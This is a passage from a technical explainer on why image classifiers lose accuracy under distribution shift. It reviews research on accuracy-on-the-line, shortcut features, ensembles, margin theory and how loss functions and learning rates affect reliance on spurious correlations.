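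The broad and faint features identify the label equally well on clean data. A classifier that uses the broad feature can give it a weight of 1, but one that uses the faint feature needs a weight of 5 to get the same signal. Noise of 0.5 is small next to the gap of 4 between the broad feature's two class averages, but it is more than half the faint feature's gap of 0.8. The table adds the classifier that is most accurate on clean data, which gives the broad feature a weight of 2 and the faint feature a weight of 10. It also adds a shift that weakens both features' class averages by a tenth.

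| Features used | Clean accuracy | Both averages 10% weaker | Noise with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad only | 97.7% | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| Faint only | 97.7% | 96.4% | 77.1% |
| Both, best weights for clean data | 99.8% | 99.5% | 91.5% |

For the classifier that uses only the broad feature, the noise is about as harmful as the mild rescaling. The classifier with the best clean accuracy stays the best under rescaling, but under noise it does worse than the classifier that uses only the broad feature, though still far better than the one that uses only the faint feature. The ranking changes because noise obscures the faint feature much more than the broad one. The average of each feature still indicates the right label, so no shortcut has reversed.

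Miller and colleagues ran a larger simulation of this kind with 500 features, ten of which had a hundredth of the variance of the rest. Adding noise raised the variance of the ordinary features by a quarter but multiplied that of the ten low-variance features by 26. The linear relationship between accuracy on clean data and accuracy on noisy data disappeared. The classifiers that did well on noisy data were those trained with a strong penalty on $\lVert w\rVert^2$, as the formula implies.

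They also tested the idea on real networks. If independent noise breaks the line because its covariance differs from that of the images, noise with the same covariance as the images should largely restore it. They added both kinds to the CIFAR-10 test pictures at similar strength. The line had an $R^2$ of 0.44 with independent noise and 0.93 with matched noise. This is good evidence, because the theory determined in advance which property of the noise to change. However, a network is not a linear classifier of pixels, and the fit with matched noise is still looser than the $R^2$ of about 0.99 for fog and re-collected photographs.

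The same condition is more relevant inside a network, because the last layer is a linear classifier whose inputs are the features that the earlier layers compute. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares the averages and covariances of these features for clean and noisy CIFAR-10 pictures. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two averages point in the same direction or two covariances have the same shape, whatever their size. The comparison covers ordinary networks and networks after test-time adaptation, a family of methods that adjust a trained network using unlabelled pictures from the new data. The simplest method tested recomputes the averages and variances that the network uses to normalise its internal signals. Each similarity in the table is an average over different architectures.

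| Networks | Similarity of class averages | Similarity of covariances | Slope from theory | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.69 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Normalisation recomputed | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| TENT, which also trains the network to be more confident | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Unadapted networks that scored 92 to 95 percent on clean pictures scored anywhere from 10 to 50 percent on noisy ones, and the $R^2$ between clean and noisy accuracy was 0.39. After TENT, the $R^2$ was 1.0 to the nearest tenth. The slope of the new line was close to $\alpha/\gamma$, which Kim and colleagues calculated from the average change in the size of the class averages and covariances. On tissue slides from a new hospital, where unadapted networks also fail to form a line, TENT raised the $R^2$ from 0.33 to 0.97.

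So the line appears when the shift inside the network is a rescaling, and its slope is close to the predicted one. But adaptation changes several things at once, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why it turns a complicated shift into a simple one. Users also can't predict from the Gaussian theory which shifts will preserve the line. Miller and colleagues could not use it to explain why fog does, or why many corruptions give straighter lines on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

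### Shortcuts that keep working

A rescaling factor summarises what happens to the data but doesn't explain it. One possible reason accuracy falls only a little is that the shortcuts still work. For example, a network that uses grass to recognise cows can still do well on new photographs if most of the cows in them are also standing on grass.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, used this to criticise how researchers test robustness. Many benchmarks are meant to test whether a model relies on spurious correlations, or shortcuts. If a shortcut remains helpful in the benchmark's new data, a model that uses it is more accurate on both the original and the new data, so the benchmark rewards the reliance it was meant to detect. They call such a benchmark misspecified. They derived necessary and sufficient conditions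 for a shift to reveal reliance on shortcuts, and proved that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition in words, which is that the link between shortcut and label must reverse in the new data, or the shortcut's signal must become weak enough relative to its noise.

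In a simple Gaussian case, a classifier can still benefit from a shortcut that has lost more than half its strength in the new data. Suppose a core feature and a shortcut are independent in training, and each has class averages of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1. The core feature alone gives 84.1 percent accuracy, or $\Phi(1)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Weighting the two equally, which is the best choice in training, gives $\Phi(\sqrt2)$, or 92.1 percent. If the shortcut's averages shrink to a fraction $\kappa$ of their training values in the new data, the equally weighted classifier's accuracy becomes $\Phi((1+\kappa)/\sqrt2)$. This is still higher than the core feature's 84.1 percent as long as $\kappa$ is above 0.41.

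The shortcut can therefore lose more than half of its strength before a model would have done better to ignore it. At $\kappa=0.7$ the classifier that uses both features is still 88.5 percent accurate. Its accuracy falls to 76.0 percent if the shortcut disappears and to 50 percent if the link fully reverses. If the averages stay the same but the shortcut becomes noisier, the break-even point comes when its standard deviation reaches 1.73 times the original.

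Salaudeen and colleagues still found accuracy on the line for most of the leading datasets they audited. The datasets came from two widely used suites, DomainBed and WILDS, according to *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. WILDS is the source of the satellite, wildlife and tissue images in the previous section. The article contrasts these datasets with a collection of chest X-rays in which patients with a collapsed lung often already had a chest tube, the treatment for it. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

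Some datasets, such as the Colored MNIST set described by Ye and colleagues, are designed so that a correlation reverses between training and testing. Its handwritten digits are red or green, and colour strongly predicts the label in the training data, but the correlation flips in the test data. For realistic alternatives, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that can change an established correlation.

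Whether "misspecified" is a fair word depends on what the benchmark is for. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) distinguishes between minimising average error across the settings a model will meet, which calls for using every informative feature, stable or not, and doing well in the worst setting, which calls for using only the stable features. If the satellite images of 2016 to 2018 are a fair sample of what a user will need to classify, a high score on them suggests the model will work well for that user, even if it relies on shortcuts. The score is misleading only as evidence about settings where the shortcuts fail. Nobody has a representative sample of all the settings in which people use these models, so the audit cannot establish how often shortcuts keep working in practice.

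The line is also an imperfect guide to which benchmarks expose shortcuts. It can be missing because a test set has few independent examples, and it can hide the reversals that Salaudeen and colleagues found with OODSelect.

Miller and colleagues used networks trained only on ImageNet to classify CIFAR-10 pictures. This training should not have favored the original test pictures over the re-collected ones. The line relating the networks' accuracy on the two sets was closer to equal accuracy than the line for networks trained on CIFAR-10, but still below it. Some of the usual loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from fitting CIFAR-10's own regularities, and the rest from the new pictures being harder for networks.

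### Many shortcuts that fail separately

A network might also keep its accuracy when some of its shortcuts do fail, if the others still work. Lin and colleagues developed this idea to explain why ensembles, which combine several models, do well on new data. Their example has three animals. In training, camels have brown fur and stand on sand, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and dogs have black fur and stand on a floor. One model uses shape and background, and another uses shape and fur. Both then see a brown dog on grass:

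| Model | Score for dog | Score for cow | Score for camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong and their average is right, because they agree on the core feature and make different mistakes.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) formalised this in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In training, every shortcut points to the right class. In the new data, each shortcut independently breaks with probability $p$, and a broken shortcut points to one of the three classes at random. Core features never break. Each feature that a model uses adds one point to the class it indicates, and the class with the most points wins.

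Let each of two models use two core features and three shortcuts, with no overlap. For $p=0.9$, a shortcut points to the right class only 40 percent of the time. A single model is certain to fail only if all three of its shortcuts point to the same wrong class, and it has an even chance of failing if they divide two to one between the two wrong classes. The combined model has four core features and six shortcuts, and at least four of the six must agree on a wrong class before it can go wrong. Its error rate is

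$$\frac{2p^5}{81}+\frac{17p^6}{729},$$

or 2.7 percent for $p=0.9$. Lin and colleagues give $p^3/9$ for the single model, which is 8.1 percent. Counting the cases just described gives $5p^3/27$, or 13.5 percent, and the same way of counting reproduces their formula for the pair exactly. The advantage of combining is therefore probably larger than they state.

It would be wrong to conclude that more shortcuts are always better. In their general formula, the accuracy of a model with $n_v$ core features and $n_s$ shortcuts increases with

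$$(1-p)\sqrt{n_s}+\frac{n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}} .$$

With $n_v$ fixed, adding shortcuts lowers this quantity until $n_s$ reaches $n_v/(1-p)$, and raises it after that. With five core features and $p=0.9$, the turning point is 50 shortcuts. Combining two models helps because it doubles the number of core features as well as the number of shortcuts.

In one experiment, 32 coloured patches were attached to each picture of a handwritten digit. Every patch's colour matched the digit in training, but in the test each match was broken with probability $p$. At $p=0.70$, two networks that differed only in their random starting weights each had an accuracy of about 71 percent, and combining them raised it to 78.6 percent. At $p=0.90$, the figures were about 26 and 29.3 percent. With a single patch, both networks learned the same shortcut, so combining them gained little. The low scores also show that the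 networks were far from using all their clues well, since the digit itself was still visible.

Lin and colleagues found the same effect in a realistic case. They compared CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, with a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet. Across five shifted versions of ImageNet, the original averaged 58.1 percent accuracy and the copy 53.8 percent. Averaging the two networks' weights produced a network that reached 63.0 percent and correctly labelled many pictures that both of the others got wrong. The benefit shrinks if one model is much more confident than the other, because its mistakes then dominate the average. On one of the five sets, the fine-tuned copy was right only 37 percent of the time, but its average confidence was above 70 percent. Fine-tuning the copy in ways that curb overconfidence raised the combined network's accuracy to 64.9 percent.

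All this depends on shortcuts failing independently, which they may not do on natural photographs. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, distinguish shortcuts that indicate one wrong class from those that many classes share. Open sea in a CIFAR-10 picture is strongly associated with "ship", so a whole group of networks will confidently classify a plane above the sea as a ship, and averaging their predictions can't help. A white background is common to cars, ships and deer, so the networks' predictions differ and averaging can help.

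Researchers trained a group of networks and gave each picture a confusion score to see which kind of picture causes most of the loss in accuracy. The score is the entropy of the group's average prediction, averaged over training. It is 0 when all the networks are certain of the same class and about 2.3 when the prediction is spread evenly over ten classes. The mean was 0.36 on the CIFAR-10 test set, 0.55 on the re-collected CIFAR-10.1 and 0.64 on CINIC-10, and pictures with high scores accounted for most of the lost accuracy. This fits the idea that these natural shifts mostly weaken or scramble clues and seldom turn them all towards one wrong answer. However, the link between high scores and shared shortcuts is based on looking through the pictures, and some of the confident mistakes may be due to wrong labels.

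### Resilience to shifts in simple features

Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, asked which features can shift most without harm. They open with the example of a four-legged robot that carries loads over rough ground, and ask whether it will cope worse with new loads or new terrain. They argue that the answer depends on how complicated the model's use of each feature has to be.

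In their theory, a model predicts a number from a simple feature $s$ and a complex feature $c$. The correct prediction is a sum $f_\star(s)+g_\star(c)$, and it is the same function in training and in use. The model learns estimates $f$ and $g$ by minimising its training error. Let $\nu_{s,c}$ be the largest factor by which any combination of the two features is more common in the new data than in training, and let $\nu_c$ be the same for the complex feature alone. If $R$ is the model's excess error on the training distribution, the standard guarantee is that its excess error on the new data is at most $\nu_{s,c}R$. Simchowitz and colleagues proved a different bound,

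$$2\,(\nu_{s,c}\,R_f+\nu_c\,R),$$

where $R_f$ is the part of the error that comes from getting $f$ wrong.

The new bound is useful because a simple function takes fewer examples to learn, so $R_f$ can be far smaller than $R$. Suppose some combination of features becomes 100 times as common, but no value of the complex feature becomes more than twice as common. If $R=0.01$ and $R_f=0.0001$, the standard bound is 1, while the new one is 0.06 because the factor of 100 multiplies only $R_f$.

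Simchowitz and colleagues also tested neural networks on synthetic tasks, image benchmarks and robot control, using a model's generalisation on familiar data as a stand-in for complexity. The networks were consistently more resilient to shifts in the simpler features. They suggest that this may be why ordinary training is hard to beat on shifted data, even with methods designed for it.

The theorem is consistent with the cow example, where a feature as simple as background colour causes errors, because its guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that a combination of features must occur in training for the bound to cover it. If one cow in a hundred stood on sand in training and half do in the new data, the ratio for that combination is about 50, and the model has had some chance to learn that sand does not rule out a cow. If no training cow stood on sand, the ratio is infinite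 and there is no guarantee. The second assumption is that the two features together give the same information about the label in training and in new data. The theorem therefore explains why a model might tolerate a change in how often it sees sand, but it does not cover a background that gives extra information about the label only in training.

### When many features move at once

Noise and rotation alter nearly every pixel, so they probably disturb many features at once. The four explanations differ on whether the number of features matters.

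In the Gaussian theory, a large push to the data can have little effect on accuracy if its direction is unrelated to the classifier. With the simulation's values, the line predicts that a model with 84.1 percent accuracy on clean data will have 75.8 percent after the shift. A typical random push, spread over all 100,000 features, changes that second figure by about 1.5 points in either direction. Miller and colleagues also tried a push only 3 percent as long, aimed directly against one classifier's weights. By their formula, it would lower this model's accuracy to about 59 percent.

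Independent noise is untargeted, but it adds spread in every direction, so a classifier that amplifies many faint features picks up some noise from each. Rotation systematically moves the average picture of each class, so the new signal is $w\cdot\mu'$, where $\mu'$ is the average of the rotated pictures. This signal can be large, zero or negative, depending on the classifier. The theory does not imply that all models lose accuracy at the same rate under such a change.

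If accuracy carries over because shortcuts keep working, it depends on which features a change weakens most. In the example with two equally strong features, the model that uses both remains more accurate than the one that uses only the core feature if a change shrinks both features by the same factor. If the change mainly weakens the shortcut, the model that uses both eventually becomes less accurate. Noise mainly weakens the shortcut whenever the shortcut is the fainter feature, so a harmless-looking corruption can meet Salaudeen and colleagues' condition for a revealing test even when a new set of photographs does not.

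Using many shortcuts doesn't protect a model if they all fail together. If all the shortcuts in a picture break at once in Lin and colleagues' setting with $p=0.9$, and all point to the same randomly chosen class, both the single model and the combined one are wrong 60 percent of the time. Each shortcut still fails as often as before, but when the failures were independent, the combined model was wrong 2.7 percent of the time. This is the worst case, because noise need not push every feature towards the same wrong class, but it shows how little can be inferred from each feature's failure rate alone.

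Simchowitz and colleagues' bound depends on how much more common a combination of features is in the new data than in training, and this ratio can become large when many features shift slightly. A change that makes certain values of one feature 1.5 times as common gives a ratio of 1.5, but the same change to 20 independent features gives a ratio of $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, for their combination. A grainy or tilted picture may be a combination that never occurred in training, in which case the ratio is infinite. The bound is an upper limit on error, so it doesn't imply that the model will fail on such a picture, but it no longer gives any reason to expect success.

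## Why training puts weight on shortcut features

When the core feature is hard to make out, a shortcut adds useful information in training, so networks can be expected to rely on it somewhat. But networks also use shortcuts when the core feature always determines the label. In Waterbirds, the bird's body determines the label in every picture, so a network that used only the bird could classify all the training pictures correctly. Ordinary training still produces networks that make many more mistakes when a bird appears against the wrong background.

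Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied why classifiers rely on shortcuts in tasks that should be easy. In these tasks the core feature predicts the label perfectly and has the same distribution in training and in use. The shortcut takes only two values in training, and within each class it is independent of the core feature, so a cow on sand looks like any other cow. The model receives the two features as separate numbers, so it does not have to disentangle them. Even simple classifiers relied on the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues traced this to two properties of the training data, which they called geometric skew and statistical skew.

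### A dataset on which the shortcut gets no weight

Most training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on the training examples. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. With two classes, each example contributes $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the model's score for that example, counted as positive if it favours the right label and negative if it favours the wrong one.

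Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the margins up even after the model gets every example right. Earlier mathematical work had shown that when a linear classifier can separate the two classes, its weights gradually line up with those of the maximum-margin classifier, which has the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

In the simplest version of the cow problem, the core feature is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the background is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. A cow on grass has a margin of $w_{\text{core}}+w_{\text{sp}}$, and a cow on sand has a margin of $w_{\text{core}}-w_{\text{sp}}$. Camels have the same two margins. If both margins are at least 1, so is their average, which is $w_{\text{core}}$. The shortest weight vector that gives margins of at least 1 therefore has $w_{\text{core}}=1$ and $w_{\text{sp}}=0$.

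This classifier ignores the background even if 99 of every 100 cows stand on grass, because it depends on which examples occur, not how often they occur. The four points do not reproduce the failure, even though they seem to contain everything that matters about cows and camels.

### Why a few exceptions are cheap to fit

In real pictures, unlike in the four points, some cows are much harder to recognise than others. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weight vector of a maximum-margin classifier became longer when they fitted it to more handwritten digits or more CIFAR-10 images. They did not prove why, but suspect that a larger sample contains more of the rare, difficult examples.

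Fitting a small group of examples takes a shorter weight vector than fitting all of them. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the shortest weight vector that classifies every training example correctly from the core feature alone, and let $w_{\min}$ be the shortest that does so for the minority, the examples whose shortcut points to the wrong label. A classifier can use the shortcut to classify the majority and something close to $w_{\min}$ for the minority. The geometric skew is the gap between the lengths of $w_{\text{all}}$ and $w_{\min}$.

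A small change to the four points shows how large the saving can be. Suppose that the faintest cow on grass has a core value of only 0.1, while the faintest cow on sand has a core value of 2.5, and that the camels mirror the cows. The background is still 1 or −1. The two requirements are now

$$0.1\,w_{\text{core}}+w_{\text{sp}}\ge 1,\qquad 2.5\,w_{\text{core}}-w_{\text{sp}}\ge 1 .$$

A classifier that ignores the background needs $w_{\text{core}}=10$. The shortest solution has $w_{\text{core}}\approx0.77$ and $w_{\text{sp}}\approx0.92$, with a length of about 1.2. If the faint cow is on sand instead, this solution gives it a score of $0.08-0.92=-0.84$ and labels it a camel.

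For shortcuts with values of ±1, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin classifier satisfies, roughly,

$$1-2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}}\;\le\; w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}-1 .$$

The lower bound also requires $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ to be fairly large, because if the core feature can fit the data with small weights, adding the shortcut reduces them little. In the example, the ratio of the two lengths is 0.4 to 10, or 0.04, and the bound gives a shortcut weight of at least 0.6. The true value is well above that, at 0.92, and the researchers say they did not try to make the bound tight. Once the ratio reaches 0.25, the lower bound no longer guarantees any reliance on the shortcut. The upper bound becomes useful when the minority is nearly as hard to fit as the whole dataset. At a ratio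 of 0.9, it limits the shortcut's weight to at most 0.11.

The bounds suggest that a classifier should rely more on the shortcut as exceptions become rarer, and the researchers observed this. They gave each handwritten digit an extra number representing a background colour. They varied how often this number matched the label in training, and it never matched in the test. The maximum-margin classifier's test accuracy fell as the training correlation grew stronger. A ResNet, a widely used deep image network, also lost at least 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures containing a coloured line whose colour had matched the class in training. The theorem does not cover ResNets, but the researchers argue that they too need larger weights to fit more of CIFAR-10.

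### Early steps that fade slowly

Geometric skew concerns the classifier that training would reach if it ran forever. Statistical skew, the other mechanism Nagarajan and colleagues describe, comes from stopping training earlier, and it affects even the original four points.

When all the weights are zero, every example has the same margin and so counts equally in the gradient. The first step therefore changes each feature's weight in proportion to the average of label times feature. This average is 1 for the core feature. For a background that agrees with the label with probability $p$, it is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, or 0.8 if 90 percent of the animals appear against their usual background. Later steps favour the core feature, but they are much smaller because the loss has already fallen.

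On the four points, one can solve for the weights exactly if the steps are tiny and the loss is $e^{-m}$, a close relative of cross-entropy. After training time $t$ (the number of steps times their size), animals against their usual background have a margin of $m_{\text{usual}}=\ln(1+2pt)$. The exceptions, which make up a share $q=1-p$ of the examples, have a smaller margin of $m_{\text{exc}}=\ln(1+2qt)$. The first margin is the sum of the two weights and the second is their difference, so

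$$\frac{w_{\text{sp}}}{w_{\text{core}}}=\frac{m_{\text{usual}}-m_{\text{exc}}}{m_{\text{usual}}+m_{\text{exc}}} .$$

| Training time $t$ | Ratio if the background agrees 90% of the time | Ratio if it agrees 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The ratio goes to zero, as the maximum-margin result requires, but late in training, halving it requires squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues proved a general version for easy tasks without geometric skew, in which the shortcut's relative contribution shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, multiplied by a factor that is zero at $p=0.5$ and grows with the correlation. On the four points, this leftover weight is harmless by itself because the core feature always outweighs it. It matters when the core signal is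 weak or the shortcut takes a larger value than it had in training.

Both skews are usually present in real training, so the researchers designed an experiment to separate them. They made two versions of each image in a set, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that disagreed. This control set had neither skew. They then duplicated the images with agreeing shortcuts until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates contain nothing new to fit, so the geometry stayed the same and only the frequencies changed.

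An ordinary fully connected network trained on digits and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 both became less robust to changes in the shortcut when trained on the duplicated set. Frequency alone can therefore increase a deep network's reliance on a shortcut, even when every image with the shortcut has a counterpart that contradicts it. In linear models on easy tasks, the two skews together seem to account for all of the reliance, because the upper bounds force the shortcut's weight towards zero when both skews disappear. Nagarajan and colleagues do not claim that the two skews account for all of the reliance in deep networks.

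### Simple features crowd out complex ones

In all these tasks, a linear classifier can use the core feature directly. But in a real photograph, working out an animal's shape takes far more computation than detecting green. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of this difference in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They defined a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between the classes in five bands needs four.

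In one experiment, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class always had a 0 and a car, and the other always had a 1 and a truck. Four kinds of deep network reached 100 percent accuracy using only the digit. Shuffling the photographs among the pictures had essentially no effect on the networks' output scores, but shuffling the digits left the scores unrelated to the labels. Yet one of the four networks learned to tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone.

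Networks preferred simple features even when this lowered their accuracy on new data of the same kind. Shah and colleagues built a dataset with one simple feature that could give at most 95 percent accuracy and many complex features that could each give 100 percent. Fully connected networks trained on it scored about 95 percent on new data of the same kind, and fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the simple feature. They scored between 98.4 and 99.9 percent on the training data, which suggests that they memorised most of the examples they could not classify from the simple feature. When the same networks were trained without the simple feature, they learned the complex ones and reached 100 percent.

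These results fit poorly with a pure maximum-margin account. A classifier that used all the features in Shah and colleagues' data would have a much larger margin (the distance from an input to the decision boundary), and the networks could have represented such a classifier. The theory for linear models therefore does not apply directly to deep networks. The networks also ignored the complex features completely, but the datasets were artificial, and this extreme result may not hold for photographs of animals.

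### Predictive features and available features

Complexity is only one of the things that affect how easily a model can use a feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label in training) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They generated data from two hidden features, placed both in an input of 100 numbers and amplified one of the features. They then compared each trained model with the statistically best classifier for the same data, which also relies on the shortcut to some extent. They call any reliance beyond that "shortcut bias".

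When both features were 90 percent predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive than the core feature. This bias increased with the number of layers and was much smaller in networks without a nonlinear step between layers.

Hermann and colleagues also studied very wide two-layer networks mathematically. Let $\mu$ be the distance of a feature's class averages from zero, measured in standard deviations, and $a$ its amplification. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, the output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger $a\mu$. For a core feature that is 90 percent predictive and a shortcut that is 85 percent predictive, $\mu$ is 1.28 and 1.04, so the network becomes more sensitive to the shortcut once it is amplified about 24 percent more than the core feature.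 Linear networks show no such bias. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity analysed, so the result indicates which feature the output is more sensitive to but not by how much.

In pictures, larger features are more available. A ResNet that classified images by the colours of a circle and a square relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more predictive. On Waterbirds, the researchers made the bird 99 percent predictive and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with conflicting backgrounds fell much more than it would for the best possible classifier. Accuracy on these birds improved when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches of the background or its colour. Background may therefore be a common shortcut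 partly because it fills so much of the frame.

If ease of use matters this much, a shortcut that is harder to learn than the core feature should do little damage. Murali, Puli and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), using joined pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. They measured difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before the answer given by its internal representation of a picture stops changing. In training, both halves of each picture always matched the label. They then tested the network with the shortcut half blanked out.

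| Shortcut half (average depth) | Core half (average depth) | Accuracy with the shortcut blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Coats and dresses (3.9) | 98.95% |
| Digits (2.2) | Coats and dresses (3.9) | 50.75% |
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.30% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.48% |
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| White patch on one class of characters (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.78% |

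Murali and colleagues call a shortcut harmful if removing its correlation with the label would make the training task harder for the model, and benign otherwise. All six networks scored above 98.9 percent on new images like the training images, so ordinary validation would not have revealed which shortcuts were harmful. The last row is less certain than the others because its results varied by about 20 points between training runs.

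Whether a shortcut is harmful also depends on the model. In one task, a white patch appears at the bottom left of even digits and at the bottom right of odd ones. A fully connected network learns to use the patch's position. A Deep Sets model processes pieces of the image separately and combines them without regard to their location, so it cannot use the patch's position and is not harmed by the patch.

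### The part played by the loss function

None of this fully explains why a network keeps relying on the shortcut late in training, when it could still lower its error by using the core feature. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute much of this to the loss function. They argue that simplicity bias describes only early training. They also point out that Nagarajan and colleagues' lower bound guarantees a nonzero weight on the shortcut, but that such a weight does not always cause errors.

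The main example adds noise to the four points. The core feature equals the label, while the shortcut is ten times as large and agrees with the label 90 percent of the time in the training data. Another 298 input numbers are pure noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right, but its accuracy was below 40 percent on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time. It was right on about 90 percent of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30 percent of the rest.

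The shortcut feature is large, so a small weight on it is enough to classify the majority. That leaves about 100 exceptions, which the classifier memorises from their noise. The dot product of a pattern of 298 noise values with itself is about 298, while the dot product of two unrelated patterns is typically about 17, positive or negative. Weights built from the exceptions' noise therefore raise the exceptions' margins a lot and change the other examples' margins much less. New examples have different noise, so this memorisation does not help classify them.

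Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature when the shortcut is strong and large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. Hermann and colleagues probably found so little bias in linear models because their inputs contained only the two features, with no noise that a linear model could use to memorise examples.

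Puli and colleagues propose making all the margins equal instead of letting them grow without limit. On the four points, equal margins mean that $w_{\text{core}}+w_{\text{sp}}=w_{\text{core}}-w_{\text{sp}}$, which requires $w_{\text{sp}}=0$. They proved that the same holds in their noisy task when there are fewer weights than examples. They then designed losses that rise again once a margin passes a chosen value, and trained deep networks with four of them. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of label and shortcut rose from 70.8 percent to between 75.9 and 80.5 percent, depending on the loss. For hair colour in celebrity photographs, it rose from 72.8 percent to between 79.4 and 82.8 percent. These are averages over only two training runs, but all four losses helped on every dataset tested. The worst groups still had error rates of about 20 percent, so the loss is probably one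 cause among several.

The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, also affects how much a network relies on shortcuts. In the hair-colour task, Puli and colleagues found that the choice of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) could change the worst group's accuracy by more than 20 points under ordinary cross-entropy. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the learning rate on several kinds of network and on both artificial and natural shortcuts. Larger rates consistently reduced reliance on the shortcut, up to the point where training became unstable. Networks trained with larger rates also relied less on the background in ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, which had no planted shortcut.

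The two groups explain this differently. Puli and colleagues think that large steps keep training from maximising the margins. Barsbey and colleagues think that large steps make the network's scores grow quickly while it still relies on the shortcut, so that it makes very confident mistakes on the exceptions. Suppose a tenth of the examples are exceptions and the network gives every example a score of size $k$ in favour of the label its shortcut indicates. The exceptions then contribute 32 percent of the total cross-entropy loss when $k=1$, 87 percent when $k=3$ and 99 percent when $k=5$. The next steps mostly correct the mistakes on the exceptions, which pushes the network away from the shortcut.

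Barsbey and colleagues found that networks ended up more accurate on data without the shortcut if exceptions to it had accounted for a larger share of the loss at some point in training. That supports their explanation, but a larger learning rate changes many other things, and both explanations could hold at different stages of training. Theirs also requires the training data to contain exceptions, such as cows on sand, because the network has to make confident mistakes on them to be pushed away from relying on grass.

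### When no known shortcut is left

All these accounts start from a correlation between some feature and the label. *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance* (Lynch, Kaddour and Silva, 2022) describes a dataset built to remove every conceivable source of spurious correlation between human-interpretable factors. Classifiers trained on it still did worse on out-of-distribution data than on familiar data. The researchers present this as evidence that carefully balancing the data cannot close the gap.

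Their result does not rule out correlations that no person would notice. For example, Nagarajan and colleagues examined a failure under a colour tint that was unrelated to the label, and traced it to a hidden correlation between the label and a difference between colour channels. Balancing also does not address values that never occur in training, such as the blue studio floor. Even so, the objection is serious for anyone who attributes the whole loss of accuracy to known shortcuts.

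*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a mechanism that does not require features to be correlated with the label. Its first experiment concerned effective robustness, which is how far a model's out-of-distribution accuracy exceeds what the usual linear trend predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. CLIP has high effective robustness. The researchers trained new networks with the same architecture to reproduce the representations that CLIP and similar models compute for the training images. The new networks did about as well as the originals on in-distribution data, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness between ordinary networks and the originals.

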